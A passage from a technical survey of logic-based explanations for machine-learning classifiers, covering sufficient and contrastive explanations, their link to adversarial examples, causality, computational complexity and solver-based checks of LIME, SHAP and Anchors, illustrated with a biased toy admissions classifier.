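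The similarity between explanations and attacks is not limited to logic. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that one can find both by solving the same optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, y the desired output and λ a number that sets the balance between staying close to x and reaching y. Whether the result is a useful explanation or evidence of a defect depends on whether the change should matter, which the formula does not determine.

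Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) prove in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that a generalised form of hitting-set duality connects explanations and adversarial examples. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* describes this result as separate from the duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, because it concerns explanations that don't depend on a particular instance. C3 illustrates such a relation. Its minimal rules are G ∧ E, G ∧ M and G ∧ R for admission, and ¬G and ¬E ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬R for refusal. Every admission rule contradicts every refusal rule on at least one feature, because otherwise some applicant would satisfy both rules and C3 would have to admit and refuse the same person.

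Conversely, any set of feature values that contradicts every refusal rule forces admission, since each refused applicant satisfies at least one of those rules. Such a set must include a good GPA to contradict ¬G, and a passed exam, being male or a rich hometown to contradict ¬E ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬R. The smallest sets that do both are the three admission rules. One can therefore derive each class's rules from the other's.

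The refusal rules also show which changes to Bob would make C3 refuse him. He conflicts with ¬G only on his GPA, and with ¬E ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬R only on his gender and hometown, so changing either his GPA or both his gender and hometown would lead to refusal. These two sets of features are his contrastive explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues give algorithms that compute adversarial examples from explanations, and explanations from adversarial examples.

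*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses a similar relation to explain text classifiers. Each altered input with a different prediction rules out every candidate explanation that fixes none of the changed features. For Bob, Nancy rules out all sets that contain neither M nor R, and a version of Bob with poor grades rules out all sets without G. {G, M} is one of the smallest sets left, and a solver can confirm that it is sufficient. The paper speeds up this search by generating batches of adversarial inputs, which reduces the number of queries to the solver. These inputs differ from the original in only a few features, so each one rules out more candidates.

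*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* notes that, because of this relation, a published explanation may contain enough information about a model to help someone attack it. For example, Nancy can learn from her contrastive explanation {R} that she would get in if she claimed to come from a rich hometown.

### Causes in the input, the model and the training data

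The question "What caused Bob's admission?" can be about his application, the part of the model that produced the decision, or the training data that led to that part. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations answer only the question about his application. Both are defined using only the function κ from inputs to classes, so two classifiers with the same function have the same explanations, even if they differ internally.

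For example, one programmer may implement C3 as G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R) and another as three rules, G ∧ E, G ∧ M and G ∧ R. Bob's explanations are the same for both programs, but the repairs differ. To remove the dependence on gender and hometown, the first programmer has to take M and R out of the bracket, and the second has to delete the rules G ∧ M and G ∧ R. In a neural network with the same behaviour, the dependence might be spread over many weights, and {M, R} would not indicate which ones.

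Reiter's theory of diagnosis identifies faulty parts, but it needs a description of how each part should behave. An engineer knows what an and-gate should output, but a trained network usually has no specification for its individual units. The theory is easier to apply to the list of rules. If the college knows that it should have refused Bob, it can look for a minimal set of rules whose removal would lead to his refusal. That set contains G ∧ M and G ∧ R, since either rule alone would still admit him.

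To find out whether M and R are in C3 because of the training data, one would have to change the records and retrain, like the programmer whose classifier mistook cars for animals. Testing an input that differs from Bob's cannot replace this experiment, because the classifier has already been trained.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* gives a more general reason for the limit. It treats a classifier as a very simple causal system with two layers, the input features and the output. Because there are no intermediate variables, many distinctions from the theory of causation disappear, including the one between correlation and causation. This causal system has no variable for a neuron or a training example, so neither can appear as a cause.

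The two-layer model also leaves out how the features affect one another in the world. {M, R} means that C3 would refuse an application with the same grades and exam result but a different gender and hometown. The college might still have admitted Bob if he had been born a girl in a poorer town, because growing up there might have affected his grades.

### Actual causality

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed general definitions of what it means for one event to cause another. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, compare logic-based explanations with a leading one, which goes back to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. This definition represents the world as variables connected by equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and a choice of those outside values is called a context.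 A set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- X had the values x, and the outcome occurred.
- With different values for X, the outcome would not have occurred, provided that one holds some set of other variables, possibly an empty one, at their actual values.
- No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Holding other variables fixed matters when a change in X would spread through the model. In a two-layer model of a classifier, the features do not influence each other, so those outside X keep their values when X changes. The second condition then requires only that some change to X reverses the prediction. Together with the third condition, this is the definition of a contrastive explanation. Kelly and Chockler prove that actual causes and contrastive explanations are equivalent in this setting. The actual causes of Bob's admission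 are therefore {G} and {M, R}.

Kelly and Chockler follow Halpern's convention that part of a cause also counts as a cause. Bob's gender is therefore a cause of his admission, even though changing it alone would make no difference. This convention fits the case better than the simple "but for" test of whether Bob would have been admitted if he were not male. Neither his gender nor his hometown would count as a cause under that test.

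Sufficient reasons correspond to what Halpern, in the same theory, calls explanations. He defines an explanation relative to a set of contexts, which can be thought of as the possibilities that someone has not ruled out. Among other things, an explanation must bring about the outcome in every one of these contexts. Kelly and Chockler prove that if the set includes every possible input, explanations are the same as sufficient reasons. If the set is smaller, explanations can be weaker. For example, if one considers only applicants from rich hometowns, good grades explain Bob's admission without either protected feature.

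The choice of contexts makes a large difference for images. Kelly and Chockler model an image classifier with one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The simplest explanation is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original class when all the others are masked, so it holds in only one context. In one of their examples, the network ResNet50 classifies a picture as a ladybug, even when all but a small part of it is masked. But revealing at most 20 more pixels changes the class to a young newt, so the small part is not a sufficient reason for "ladybug".

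Kelly and Chockler also look for sets of pixels that are both sufficient (they produce the class on their own) and necessary (masking only them changes the class). Masking such a set in the ladybug picture changes the classification to "leaf beetle". In a picture that another network had wrongly classified as an ox, it changes the classification to "moped". This can give a developer some idea of how the network classifies the rest of the picture, although the confidence for "moped" was only 0.133.

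Kelly and Chockler's program doesn't need access to the model's internals and takes about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50. Across three networks and three data sets, the sufficient sets it found covered about 4 percent of the image on average. When they used LIME to rank the pixels instead, the sets covered about 14 percent, so LIME's ranking led to more superfluous pixels. The search was approximate and always replaced masked pixels with 0. The proofs of equivalence apply to the exact definitions, and the proof for sufficient reasons also requires the contexts to include every possible input. The sets in the experiments therefore lack the guarantee that a sufficient reason has.

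### Correcting the classifier

After a diagnosis has shown what is wrong, rectification can change the classifier by forcing it to obey a given rule, regardless of what it learned in training. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* sketches a logical operation for this, written c := φ, which assigns the class c to every input that satisfies φ and leaves the classification of all other inputs unchanged. For example, the operation could make a classifier label every piece of furniture with legs and a flat top as a table.

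Applying "refuse := ¬E" to C3 gives G ∧ E, which matches the college's policy and is unbiased. The new rule comes from the policy, not from Bob's explanations. If the college instead used his sufficient reason to refuse all applicants with G ∧ M, it would shut out every man, including those who passed the exam. If it refused only applicants with exactly Bob's features, Scott and Heather would still get in.

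A correction can also introduce new defects. The edit "refuse := E ∧ M" produces the version of C3 that penalised men for passing the exam, although C3 obeyed the rule about exams before that edit. The college would need to repeat its queries after each correction. It would also have to keep each correction in force. Rectification in this form overrides the classifier's answers without changing the training data, so a new classifier trained on the same data could have the same defect.

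## Computing logical explanations and what it costs

C3 has only four yes-or-no features, so one can work out the explanations of its decisions by hand. For a larger classifier, one translates the trained model into a formula and uses a solver to do the checking. The translation usually takes little computation, but the solver may need a lot. The amount depends on the type of model and on whether one wants any sufficient reason, a smallest one or all of them.

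### From a trained model to a formula

Boosted trees are a widely used model that combines many small decision trees. Each tree sends the input down a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds a number. The classifier adds up the numbers for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) shows how to encode such a model using a true-or-false variable for each feature, a number r for the output of each tree and a number v for the total of each class.

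Every path through a tree becomes an implication. In their example, a classifier sorts animals into seven classes with one tree per class, and the first tree asks only whether the animal has a tail. Its two paths become

tail → r₁ = −0.0547

¬tail → r₁ = 0.0079

The total for a class is the sum of its trees' outputs, so here v₁ = r₁. For a pit viper, the total for "reptile" is 0.0290 and the other six totals lie between −0.0552 and −0.0537, so the prediction is "reptile". The encoding turns a feature with several categories into several true-or-false variables, exactly one of which must be true. For a numerical feature, it has one variable, such as "income below 30,000", for each threshold in the trees.

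C3 also has a boosted-tree form. Take four trees with one question each, which give 3 points for a good GPA and 1 point each for passing the exam, being male and coming from a rich hometown. C3 admits exactly the applicants whose points satisfy

3G + E + M + R > 3.5

Without good grades an applicant gets at most 3 points, and with them one further condition is enough. Bob has 5 points.

The trees of a random forest vote instead of adding up scores. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that propositional logic can encode both the paths through the trees and the vote, so a SAT solver can handle them without arithmetic.

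For a neural network, the formula has a variable for every neuron. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(2x₁ + x₃, 0)

h₂ = max(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃, 0)

The network predicts class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂, and class 2 otherwise. Each "max" becomes an if-then-else statement with two cases. A network with n "max" neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which is one reason networks are hard for solvers.

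### The deletion loop

To test whether a set of features is sufficient, one gives the solver the formula for the classifier, the instance's values for those features, and the requirement that the prediction differ. If no input satisfies all three, the set is sufficient. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample.

The standard algorithm for finding a sufficient reason starts with all the features. It drops each one in turn and tests whether the remaining values still force the prediction. If they don't, it restores the feature. The table traces this for Bob for two feature orders. The third column gives the lowest number of points that an applicant with the remaining values can have, which must be above 3.5 for the set to be sufficient.

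| Feature dropped | Features still fixed | Lowest possible points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order G, E, M, R** | | | |
| G | E, M, R | 2 | restore G |
| E | G, M, R | 5 | leave out E |
| M | G, R | 4 | leave out M |
| R | G | 3 | restore R |
| **Order R, M, E, G** | | | |
| R | G, E, M | 4 | leave out R |
| M | G, E | 3 | restore M |
| E | G, M | 4 | leave out E |
| G | M | 1 | restore G |

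The first order yields {G, R} and the second {G, M}. One pass is enough, because a feature that the algorithm could not drop from a larger set is still needed in a smaller one. The algorithm therefore makes one solver call per feature. The pit viper has 17 features, and Ignatiev and colleagues give a sufficient reason that uses six of them: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

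A similar loop finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free to change, then goes through them one by one, fixing each if changes to the remaining free features can still reverse the prediction. For Bob, checking the features in the order G, E, M, R gives {M, R}, and the reverse order gives {G}.

These guarantees cover only the predicted class. {G, M} ensures that an applicant is admitted, but the total may fall from Bob's 5 points to 4. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) therefore also looks for logic-based explanations of a model's confidence.

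### What one explanation can miss

Both of Bob's sufficient reasons are correct, but {G, R} omits his gender and {G, M} omits his hometown. For Lisa, the order in which the loop drops features determines whether the result reveals the bias. If the loop drops the exam first, it returns {G, R}, which proves that C3 is biased. If it drops the hometown first, it returns {G, E}, which contains no protected feature.

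An auditor who only wants to know whether the bias exists does not need the loop. To check a single decision, the auditor can fix the unprotected features and use one query to test whether the prediction can change. For Bob, the solver would return Nancy. Checking the whole classifier also takes one query, with two copies of the formula, as it did for monotonicity. The two applicants must now agree on every unprotected feature but get different decisions.

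It is harder to find out whether a particular feature is relevant to a decision, meaning that it occurs in at least one sufficient reason. Testing that feature last, so that the loop has already dropped everything it can, does not always work. Suppose a college admits applicants who satisfy

G ∧ (E ∨ (W ∧ M))

where W is work experience. An applicant who meets all four conditions has the sufficient reasons {G, E} and {G, W, M}, so gender is relevant. But with the order W, E, G, M, the loop drops W, has to keep E and G, and then drops M. It returns {G, E}, although it tested gender last.

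A relevance query checks whether some sufficient set contains M and stops being sufficient without it. Any sufficient reason within such a set must contain M. The query is difficult because it combines "there is a set" with "for every input", which a single ordinary solver call cannot express. For random forests, Marques-Silva describes abstraction refinement, in which a solver proposes a candidate set and each counterexample rules out further candidates. He reports that this is orders of magnitude faster than translating the whole query into a formula with nested quantifiers.

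### Listing every explanation

One can also find all the explanations and look through them. Programs for this existed before anyone applied them to classifiers, because people who work with large sets of constraints often need to know why the constraints contradict one another. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of constraints that contradict one another but become consistent if any one of them is removed. A minimal correction subset is a group of constraints whose removal makes the rest consistent, but putting any one of them back would restore the contradiction.

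For Bob, these programs take the formula for C3 and the statement "the decision is a refusal" as hard constraints, which must hold, and his four feature values as soft constraints, which the program may drop. As in the comparison with fault diagnosis, the minimal unsatisfiable subsets of his values are his sufficient reasons, and the minimal correction subsets are his contrastive explanations.

Marques-Silva notes that researchers have made extensive use of algorithms like MARCO, which finds both kinds of subset in one search. One version repeatedly picks a largest set of features that it has not yet accounted for. For Bob, it can proceed like this:

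| Set tested | Sufficient? | Explanation found | Sets it can now skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| {G, E, M, R} | yes | sufficient reason {G, R} | all that contain {G, R} |
| {G, E, M} | yes | sufficient reason {G, M} | all that contain {G, M} |
| {E, M, R} | no | contrastive explanation {G} | all within {E, M, R} |
| {G, E} | no | contrastive explanation {M, R} | all within {G, E} |

If a set is sufficient, the deletion loop reduces it to a sufficient reason; otherwise, the features outside it form a contrastive explanation. That explanation is minimal because the algorithm has already found every larger set to be sufficient. After four steps, none of the original 16 sets remains, so the list is complete.

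The list of explanations can be too long to finish. In the earlier example with 20 pairs of features, an auditor could still find every relevant feature by listing the 20 contrastive explanations instead of the million sufficient reasons. In other cases both lists are long. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) enumerates explanations for single trees and random forests. Its random-forest averages for all explanations cover only the instances on which the enumeration finished.

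The search can stop as soon as M appears in one explanation, because that is enough to show that M is relevant. While the list is incomplete, M's absence does not show that it is irrelevant, even after a thousand explanations, because M may appear in one not yet found.

### Compiling the classifier into a circuit

A compiler does most of the work before anyone asks about a decision. It translates the classifier into a logical circuit with a structure that makes later questions easy. One such structure is an ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart that asks about the features in a fixed order. For C3, it can ask about grades, then the exam, then gender, then hometown, and stop as soon as the answers settle the decision. As a formula, this is

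G ∧ (E ∨ (¬E ∧ (M ∨ (¬M ∧ R))))

Darwiche and Hirth obtain the complete reason for a decision from such a circuit in two steps. A question about a feature X has the form (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), where μ is the part of the circuit that follows a yes and ν the part that follows a no. The consensus step adds a third alternative, μ ∧ ν, for cases where the answer to X doesn't matter, which leaves the circuit's output unchanged. The filtering step then replaces every literal that is false of the instance with "false".

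For the question about gender, μ is "true" and ν is R, so consensus turns it into M ∨ (¬M ∧ R) ∨ R. Bob is male, so filtering removes the middle part and leaves M ∨ R. For the question about the exam, consensus adds a copy of this part that doesn't mention the exam, and filtering again leaves M ∨ R. The result for the whole circuit is G ∧ (M ∨ R), which is Bob's complete reason. Without the consensus step, filtering would produce G ∧ ¬E ∧ M, which wrongly includes the failed exam and omits the hometown.

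Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many sufficient reasons there are. An auditor examining thousands of decisions by the same classifier can therefore compile it once and reuse the circuit.

The weakness of this approach is that the circuit can grow exponentially with the number of features. A general argument shows that no compiler can always avoid this problem. Such a circuit can answer in linear time whether a set of features is sufficient, and for neural networks that question is as hard as the problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. A compiler that quickly turned every network into a small circuit would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

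According to Darwiche and Hirth, researchers have compiled Bayesian network classifiers with discrete features and some types of neural networks. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) extends the approach to random forests. Marques-Silva sees "very significant scalability challenges" for complex models. In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues wrote that compilation lets researchers analyse many explanations together, but they expected computing each explanation on demand to scale better.

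### How hard each task is

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The number of steps in a polynomial-time algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a yes in polynomial time. "Does C3 refuse anyone with good grades?" is such a question, because Nancy's application proves that it does. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

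For some models, such as decision trees, finding one sufficient reason takes only polynomial time. In a decision tree, a set of features is insufficient if its values are compatible with some path to a leaf of another class. An algorithm can test this by checking each path, so the deletion loop needs no solver.

Monotonic classifiers are even easier to check. No feature counts against an applicant in C3, so the loop can set every free feature to its worst value and see whether the decision changes. An auditor who knows that a classifier is monotonic can prove that a set is sufficient by submitting one invented application, without seeing the formula. With more than two classes, the auditor needs two applications, one with the worst values and one with the best.

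Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as a separate piece of evidence about the class, are easy to explain for a related reason. One can write the comparison between two classes as a sum with one term per feature, and find the worst case by choosing the worst value for each feature separately. The points version of C3 has the same form. Bob can lose fewer than 1.5 of his 5 points and still get in. In the worst case, he loses no points if the loop drops the exam, and 1 point if it drops his gender or his hometown, so the loop can drop the exam and either his gender or his hometown. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) works with networks that are also additive, with a separate small network for each feature.

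For boosted trees and general neural networks, finding one sufficient reason is NP-hard. The deletion loop still needs only one solver call per feature, but each call may take a long time.

A smallest sufficient reason is harder to find. Consider the question "Is there a set of at most three features that forces this decision?" If someone proposes a set, checking it still requires a search through all inputs for a counterexample. Questions of this form, with a "there is" followed by a "for every", belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which researchers believe to be harder than NP. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarise the known results, which the table combines with those for a single sufficient reason:

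| Model | One sufficient reason | A smallest sufficient reason | A smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Neural network | NP-hard, one solver call per feature | second level | NP-hard |

They add that similar hardness results hold for combinations of trees. The difference between the last two columns is easy to see for a single tree. To find a smallest contrastive explanation, one goes to each leaf with another class, counts the features that would have to change to reach it, and takes the lowest count. Sufficient reasons have no comparable shortcut, because a sufficient reason has to rule out all those leaves at once.

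These results describe the worst case. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses, although the problem they solve is NP-complete. One therefore has to test whether explanations can be computed in practice for a particular model.

### Tree ensembles and neural networks in practice

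Logical explanations can be computed in practical time for combinations of trees. On five data sets, Ignatiev and colleagues found that computing them for boosted trees took about as long as running LIME or Anchors. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* reports that for random forests, logic-based explanations were faster to compute than heuristic ones. Later work on boosted trees used MaxSAT solvers, which look for the best solution rather than any solution. With some features fixed, such a solver can find the largest margin by which another class could beat the predicted one. If no class can beat it, the fixed features form a sufficient set.

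Progress on computing logical explanations for neural networks has been much slower. Marques-Silva dates the first experiments on unrestricted sufficient reasons for networks to 2019 and sees "no observable improvements since then". By contrast, verifiers, which are programs that prove properties of neural networks, have improved. In the lecture slides *Formal XAI*, Bassan puts the size of network they could handle at under 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025.

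But these programs most often check robustness, which concerns only inputs close to a given one. Many of them compute upper and lower bounds for each neuron, layer by layer, a technique that *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes for the CROWN family of verifiers. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bounds for all the others, the prediction cannot change. The bounds are narrow when the inputs vary only slightly, but they may become too wide to prove anything when a feature can take any value.

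Many researchers have therefore changed the question. A distance-restricted explanation is a set of features X that forces the prediction for all inputs within a distance ε of the instance:

∀x: (d(x, v) ≤ ε and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

Each step of the deletion loop is then a robustness check with some features fixed, and any counterexample is an adversarial example. The guarantee no longer covers more distant inputs, so if no change within ε can alter the prediction, the empty set is already an explanation. A small ε would be useless to an auditor of C3, because a yes-or-no feature cannot change by 0.01. The restriction would exclude any change of gender, and no protected feature could ever appear in an explanation.

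For images, small changes are more meaningful, but the loop needs one check per pixel. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation needed for each check by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge neurons that behave similarly and track the possible error, so the smaller network outputs a range for each class that is certain to include the original network's output. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

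The ranges may overlap even when the original network's prediction cannot change. In a simplified example from the paper, fixing one of three inputs gives ranges of 4 to 28 for one class and 17 to 59 for the other, which overlap, so the check is inconclusive. The algorithm then looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. In the example, this narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that fixing the one input is enough to guarantee the prediction.

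Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested this on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The times are averages per image over 100 images:

| Data set | Pixels | Hidden layers | Largest change per pixel | Standard loop | With smaller networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 fully connected, 200 neurons each | 0.01 | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
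| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 0.001 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 0.01 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

If the algorithm finishes, it returns the same explanation as the standard loop, so the extra speed doesn't reduce rigour beyond what the distance limit already does. If it runs out of time, the explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels. With a limit of 100 seconds for MNIST, the explanations averaged 204 pixels, still about a quarter of the picture, compared with 409 for the standard loop.

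The networks used in work from 2026 are still modest. *FAME* (2026) uses ResNet-2B, a network for the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10, to test how well its method scales to complex architectures. The method relies on abstract interpretation, which computes a range that is certain to contain all possible outputs but may be wider than necessary. This check never wrongly accepts a set of features as sufficient, but it may keep a feature that an exact check would remove. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* reports that verifiers can now routinely certify moderately large image networks, but that transformers, the architecture behind language models, remain a significant challenge. Bassan's slides describe verification as still not applicable to state-of-the-art models.

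### Probabilistic and sample-based explanations

Another way to relax the definition is to tolerate some exceptions. A probabilistic explanation is a set of features whose precision, as defined for Anchors, is at least a chosen threshold T. The main purpose is to shorten explanations. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that explanations for binarized neural networks, whose internal signals take only two values, became one third to two thirds shorter. However, these explanations no longer guarantee that the prediction never changes. For Bob, {G} has a precision of 7/8, so with T at 0.8 his grades alone would count as an explanation and both protected features would disappear from it, as they can with Anchors.

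Relaxing the definition does not make the computation easier. The solver now has to count or estimate the number of counterexamples instead of finding just one. The deletion loop also loses its justification, because adding a feature to a set can lower the precision. Fixing Bob's good grades alone gives a precision of 7/8, but fixing his failed exam as well lowers it to 3/4. Suppose T is 0.8 and the loop uses the order M, R, E, G. It drops M, restores R because {G, E} falls short of T, and then drops E. It ends with {G, R}, although R became unnecessary once E was dropped.

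Izza and colleagues therefore aim for sets from which no single feature can be removed, even if removing several at once might work. They cite an earlier experiment on decision trees in which 99.8 percent of such sets were minimal in the full sense. Finding a set that is certain to be minimal is NP-hard even for a decision tree, although an exact sufficient reason for a decision tree can be computed in polynomial time.

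Bassan, Huang and Katz found a version that is easier to compute. They average the precision over all instances in a fixed data set. Adding features then never lowers the average, so the deletion loop works again, and it takes polynomial time for any model, including a neural network. But the result no longer explains any particular decision. If the data set contains each of C3's 16 applicants once, {G} scores 57/64, or about 0.89, so a threshold of 0.85 would again hide the bias.

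A sample-based explanation keeps the strict definition but applies it only to recorded inputs and predictions, such as the training data. Checking a set then requires only a search of the records for a counterexample, without a solver or access to the model. Finding a smallest explanation is still computationally hard, and Marques-Silva describes using SAT solvers for it. If a college's files contain no applicant like Nancy, {G} is a sufficient reason for Bob's admission, and a complete list of his sample-based explanations would mention neither his gender nor his hometown.

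## Testing approximate explanations against logical ones

A solver can also check explanations produced by other methods. If LIME, SHAP or Anchors returns a set of features, and the classifier is available as a formula, a single query can determine whether those features guarantee the prediction. Researchers have used this test to measure how often the approximate methods fail. The failure rates are often high, but they depend on which inputs are considered possible. An explanation that passes the test may still fail to reveal a defect in the classifier.

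### Optimistic, pessimistic and realistic explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues grade each explanation as optimistic, pessimistic or realistic. The solver first looks for an input that has the instance's values for the named features but gets a different prediction. If it finds one, the explanation is optimistic. If no such input exists, the solver tries to remove the named features one by one. The explanation is pessimistic if the solver can remove at least one feature and the rest still force the prediction. Otherwise it is realistic, meaning it is a sufficient reason.

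For Bob's admission by C3, "good GPA" is optimistic because Nancy also has a good GPA and C3 rejects her. "Good GPA, male and rich hometown" is pessimistic because it needs only one of its last two conditions. "Good GPA and male" is realistic.

Their main example is the pit viper from the Zoo data, which a small boosted-tree model labels a reptile. Anchors explained this label with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad also satisfies all four conditions, but the model labels it an amphibian. The toad is in the data set, so this counterexample is a realistic input.

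The model's formula uses only seven features: tail, feathers, six legs, fins, backbone, milk and venom. The pit viper differs from the toad in only two of these, because it has a tail and is venomous. The rule from Anchors omits both but includes hair and teeth, which the model never uses. The rule's grade reflects only the missing features, because the solver checks for superfluous ones only when an explanation is sufficient.

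The solver's six-feature explanation (no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail) does include the tail, which the toad lacks. With these values, the total for every class except "reptile" is at most −0.0537. The total for "reptile" is 0.0290 if the animal is venomous and −0.0445 if it is not, so "reptile" has the highest total either way.

A solver can also repair an optimistic explanation. It runs the deletion loop on all the instance's features but tries to drop those outside the explanation first, so that more of the original explanation is likely to be kept. For the pit viper, the repair produced the six-feature explanation, which keeps "no milk" and "no fins" from the rule. The repair may not make the smallest possible change, which would be much harder to compute.

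### Results for boosted trees in 2019

A solver can check the set of features that Anchors returns, but LIME's ranking of features must first be turned into a set. To do this, Ignatiev and colleagues computed a sufficient reason for each prediction, then requested the same number of features from LIME. This gave LIME a hint about the right length that would not be available in practice.

They trained boosted trees on five data sets, with 50 trees per class and at most three questions on any path. The models predicted high incomes (*adult*), bad loans (*lending*), credit risk (*german*) and reoffending (*compas* and *recidivism*). The solver graded one explanation from each method for every distinct instance, from 778 instances in *compas* to 5,579 in *adult*. The last two columns give the average number of features in an anchor, before and after the solver corrected it:

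| Data set | Optimistic, LIME | Optimistic, Anchors | Realistic, LIME | Realistic, Anchors | Features in anchor | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *lending* | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| *adult* | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| *compas* | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| *recidivism* | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| *german* | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

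The remaining explanations were pessimistic. They made up at most 1.7 percent of Anchors' explanations, but 20.6 percent of LIME's on *compas*. Even with the right number of features, LIME can pick a set that contains a shorter sufficient reason.

The rows are ordered by the last column, and the share of optimistic anchors rises in the same order. On *lending*, one or two features usually settle the prediction, and Anchors nearly always finds them. On *german*, a corrected explanation has nine features on average, while an anchor has about two. This is expected, because the search stops as soon as the estimated precision is high enough, so it can leave out more features when a prediction depends on more of them.

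Ignatiev and colleagues had a stake in the result because they were developing the logical alternative. But anyone with the trained model can verify a counterexample by running the model on it, though judging how much the counterexample matters is harder.

### Rare and impossible counterexamples

Anchors rules are allowed some exceptions, but the solver classes a rule as optimistic if it finds a single counterexample, even an impossible one such as an unmarried husband. A critic could therefore say that the 2019 figures measure Anchors against a standard it was never meant to meet.

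Counting the exceptions can answer the first part of this objection. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues wrote a formula that is true of every input satisfying a given anchor. A program called an approximate model counter then estimated how many inputs satisfy the formula and how many of those get the original prediction. Dividing the second number by the first gives the anchor's precision over the whole input space.

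The tests covered 300 anchors on each of three data sets, using binarized neural networks with about 25 neurons per layer. Anchors' own estimates of precision averaged about 0.99. The precision calculated by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 on *adult*, 0.25 on *recidivism* and 0.13 on *lending*. On *adult*, about a third of the inputs that satisfied an anchor got a different prediction on average, far more than the 5 percent that Anchors allows.

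The counter is only approximate. With the settings used, it guarantees a count within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with 80 percent probability, though an earlier study found errors of about 4 percent in practice. A bigger problem is that the count gives every combination of feature values equal weight, while Anchors samples from a distribution based on the data. The two figures can therefore differ even if both are right, just as the precision of "good GPA" for C3 depends on how many applicants with good grades have passed the exam.

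In another count, Narodytska and colleagues included only inputs close to the original, those differing from it in at most half of the features that the anchor left open. The gap fell to 0.20 on *adult*, 0.21 on *recidivism* and 0.08 on *lending*. Distant inputs therefore account for some of the gap, but most of the gap on *recidivism* remains.

The second part of the objection concerns impossible inputs. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a solver to extract rules about the features from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They kept only rules without exceptions in that data. Let φ stand for all the rules together. An explanation X is then correct if

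∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → (φ(x) → κ(x) = κ(v))

so an input that breaks a rule no longer counts as a counterexample.

They applied this test to three kinds of model, using 62 versions of 24 public data sets. The table shows the average percentage of correct explanations, with the figure before they applied the rules followed by the figure after:

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
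|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

The objection is therefore strong. For Anchors, most failures disappeared once the solver had to follow the rules, but more than a quarter of the anchors still had a counterexample that broke no rules.

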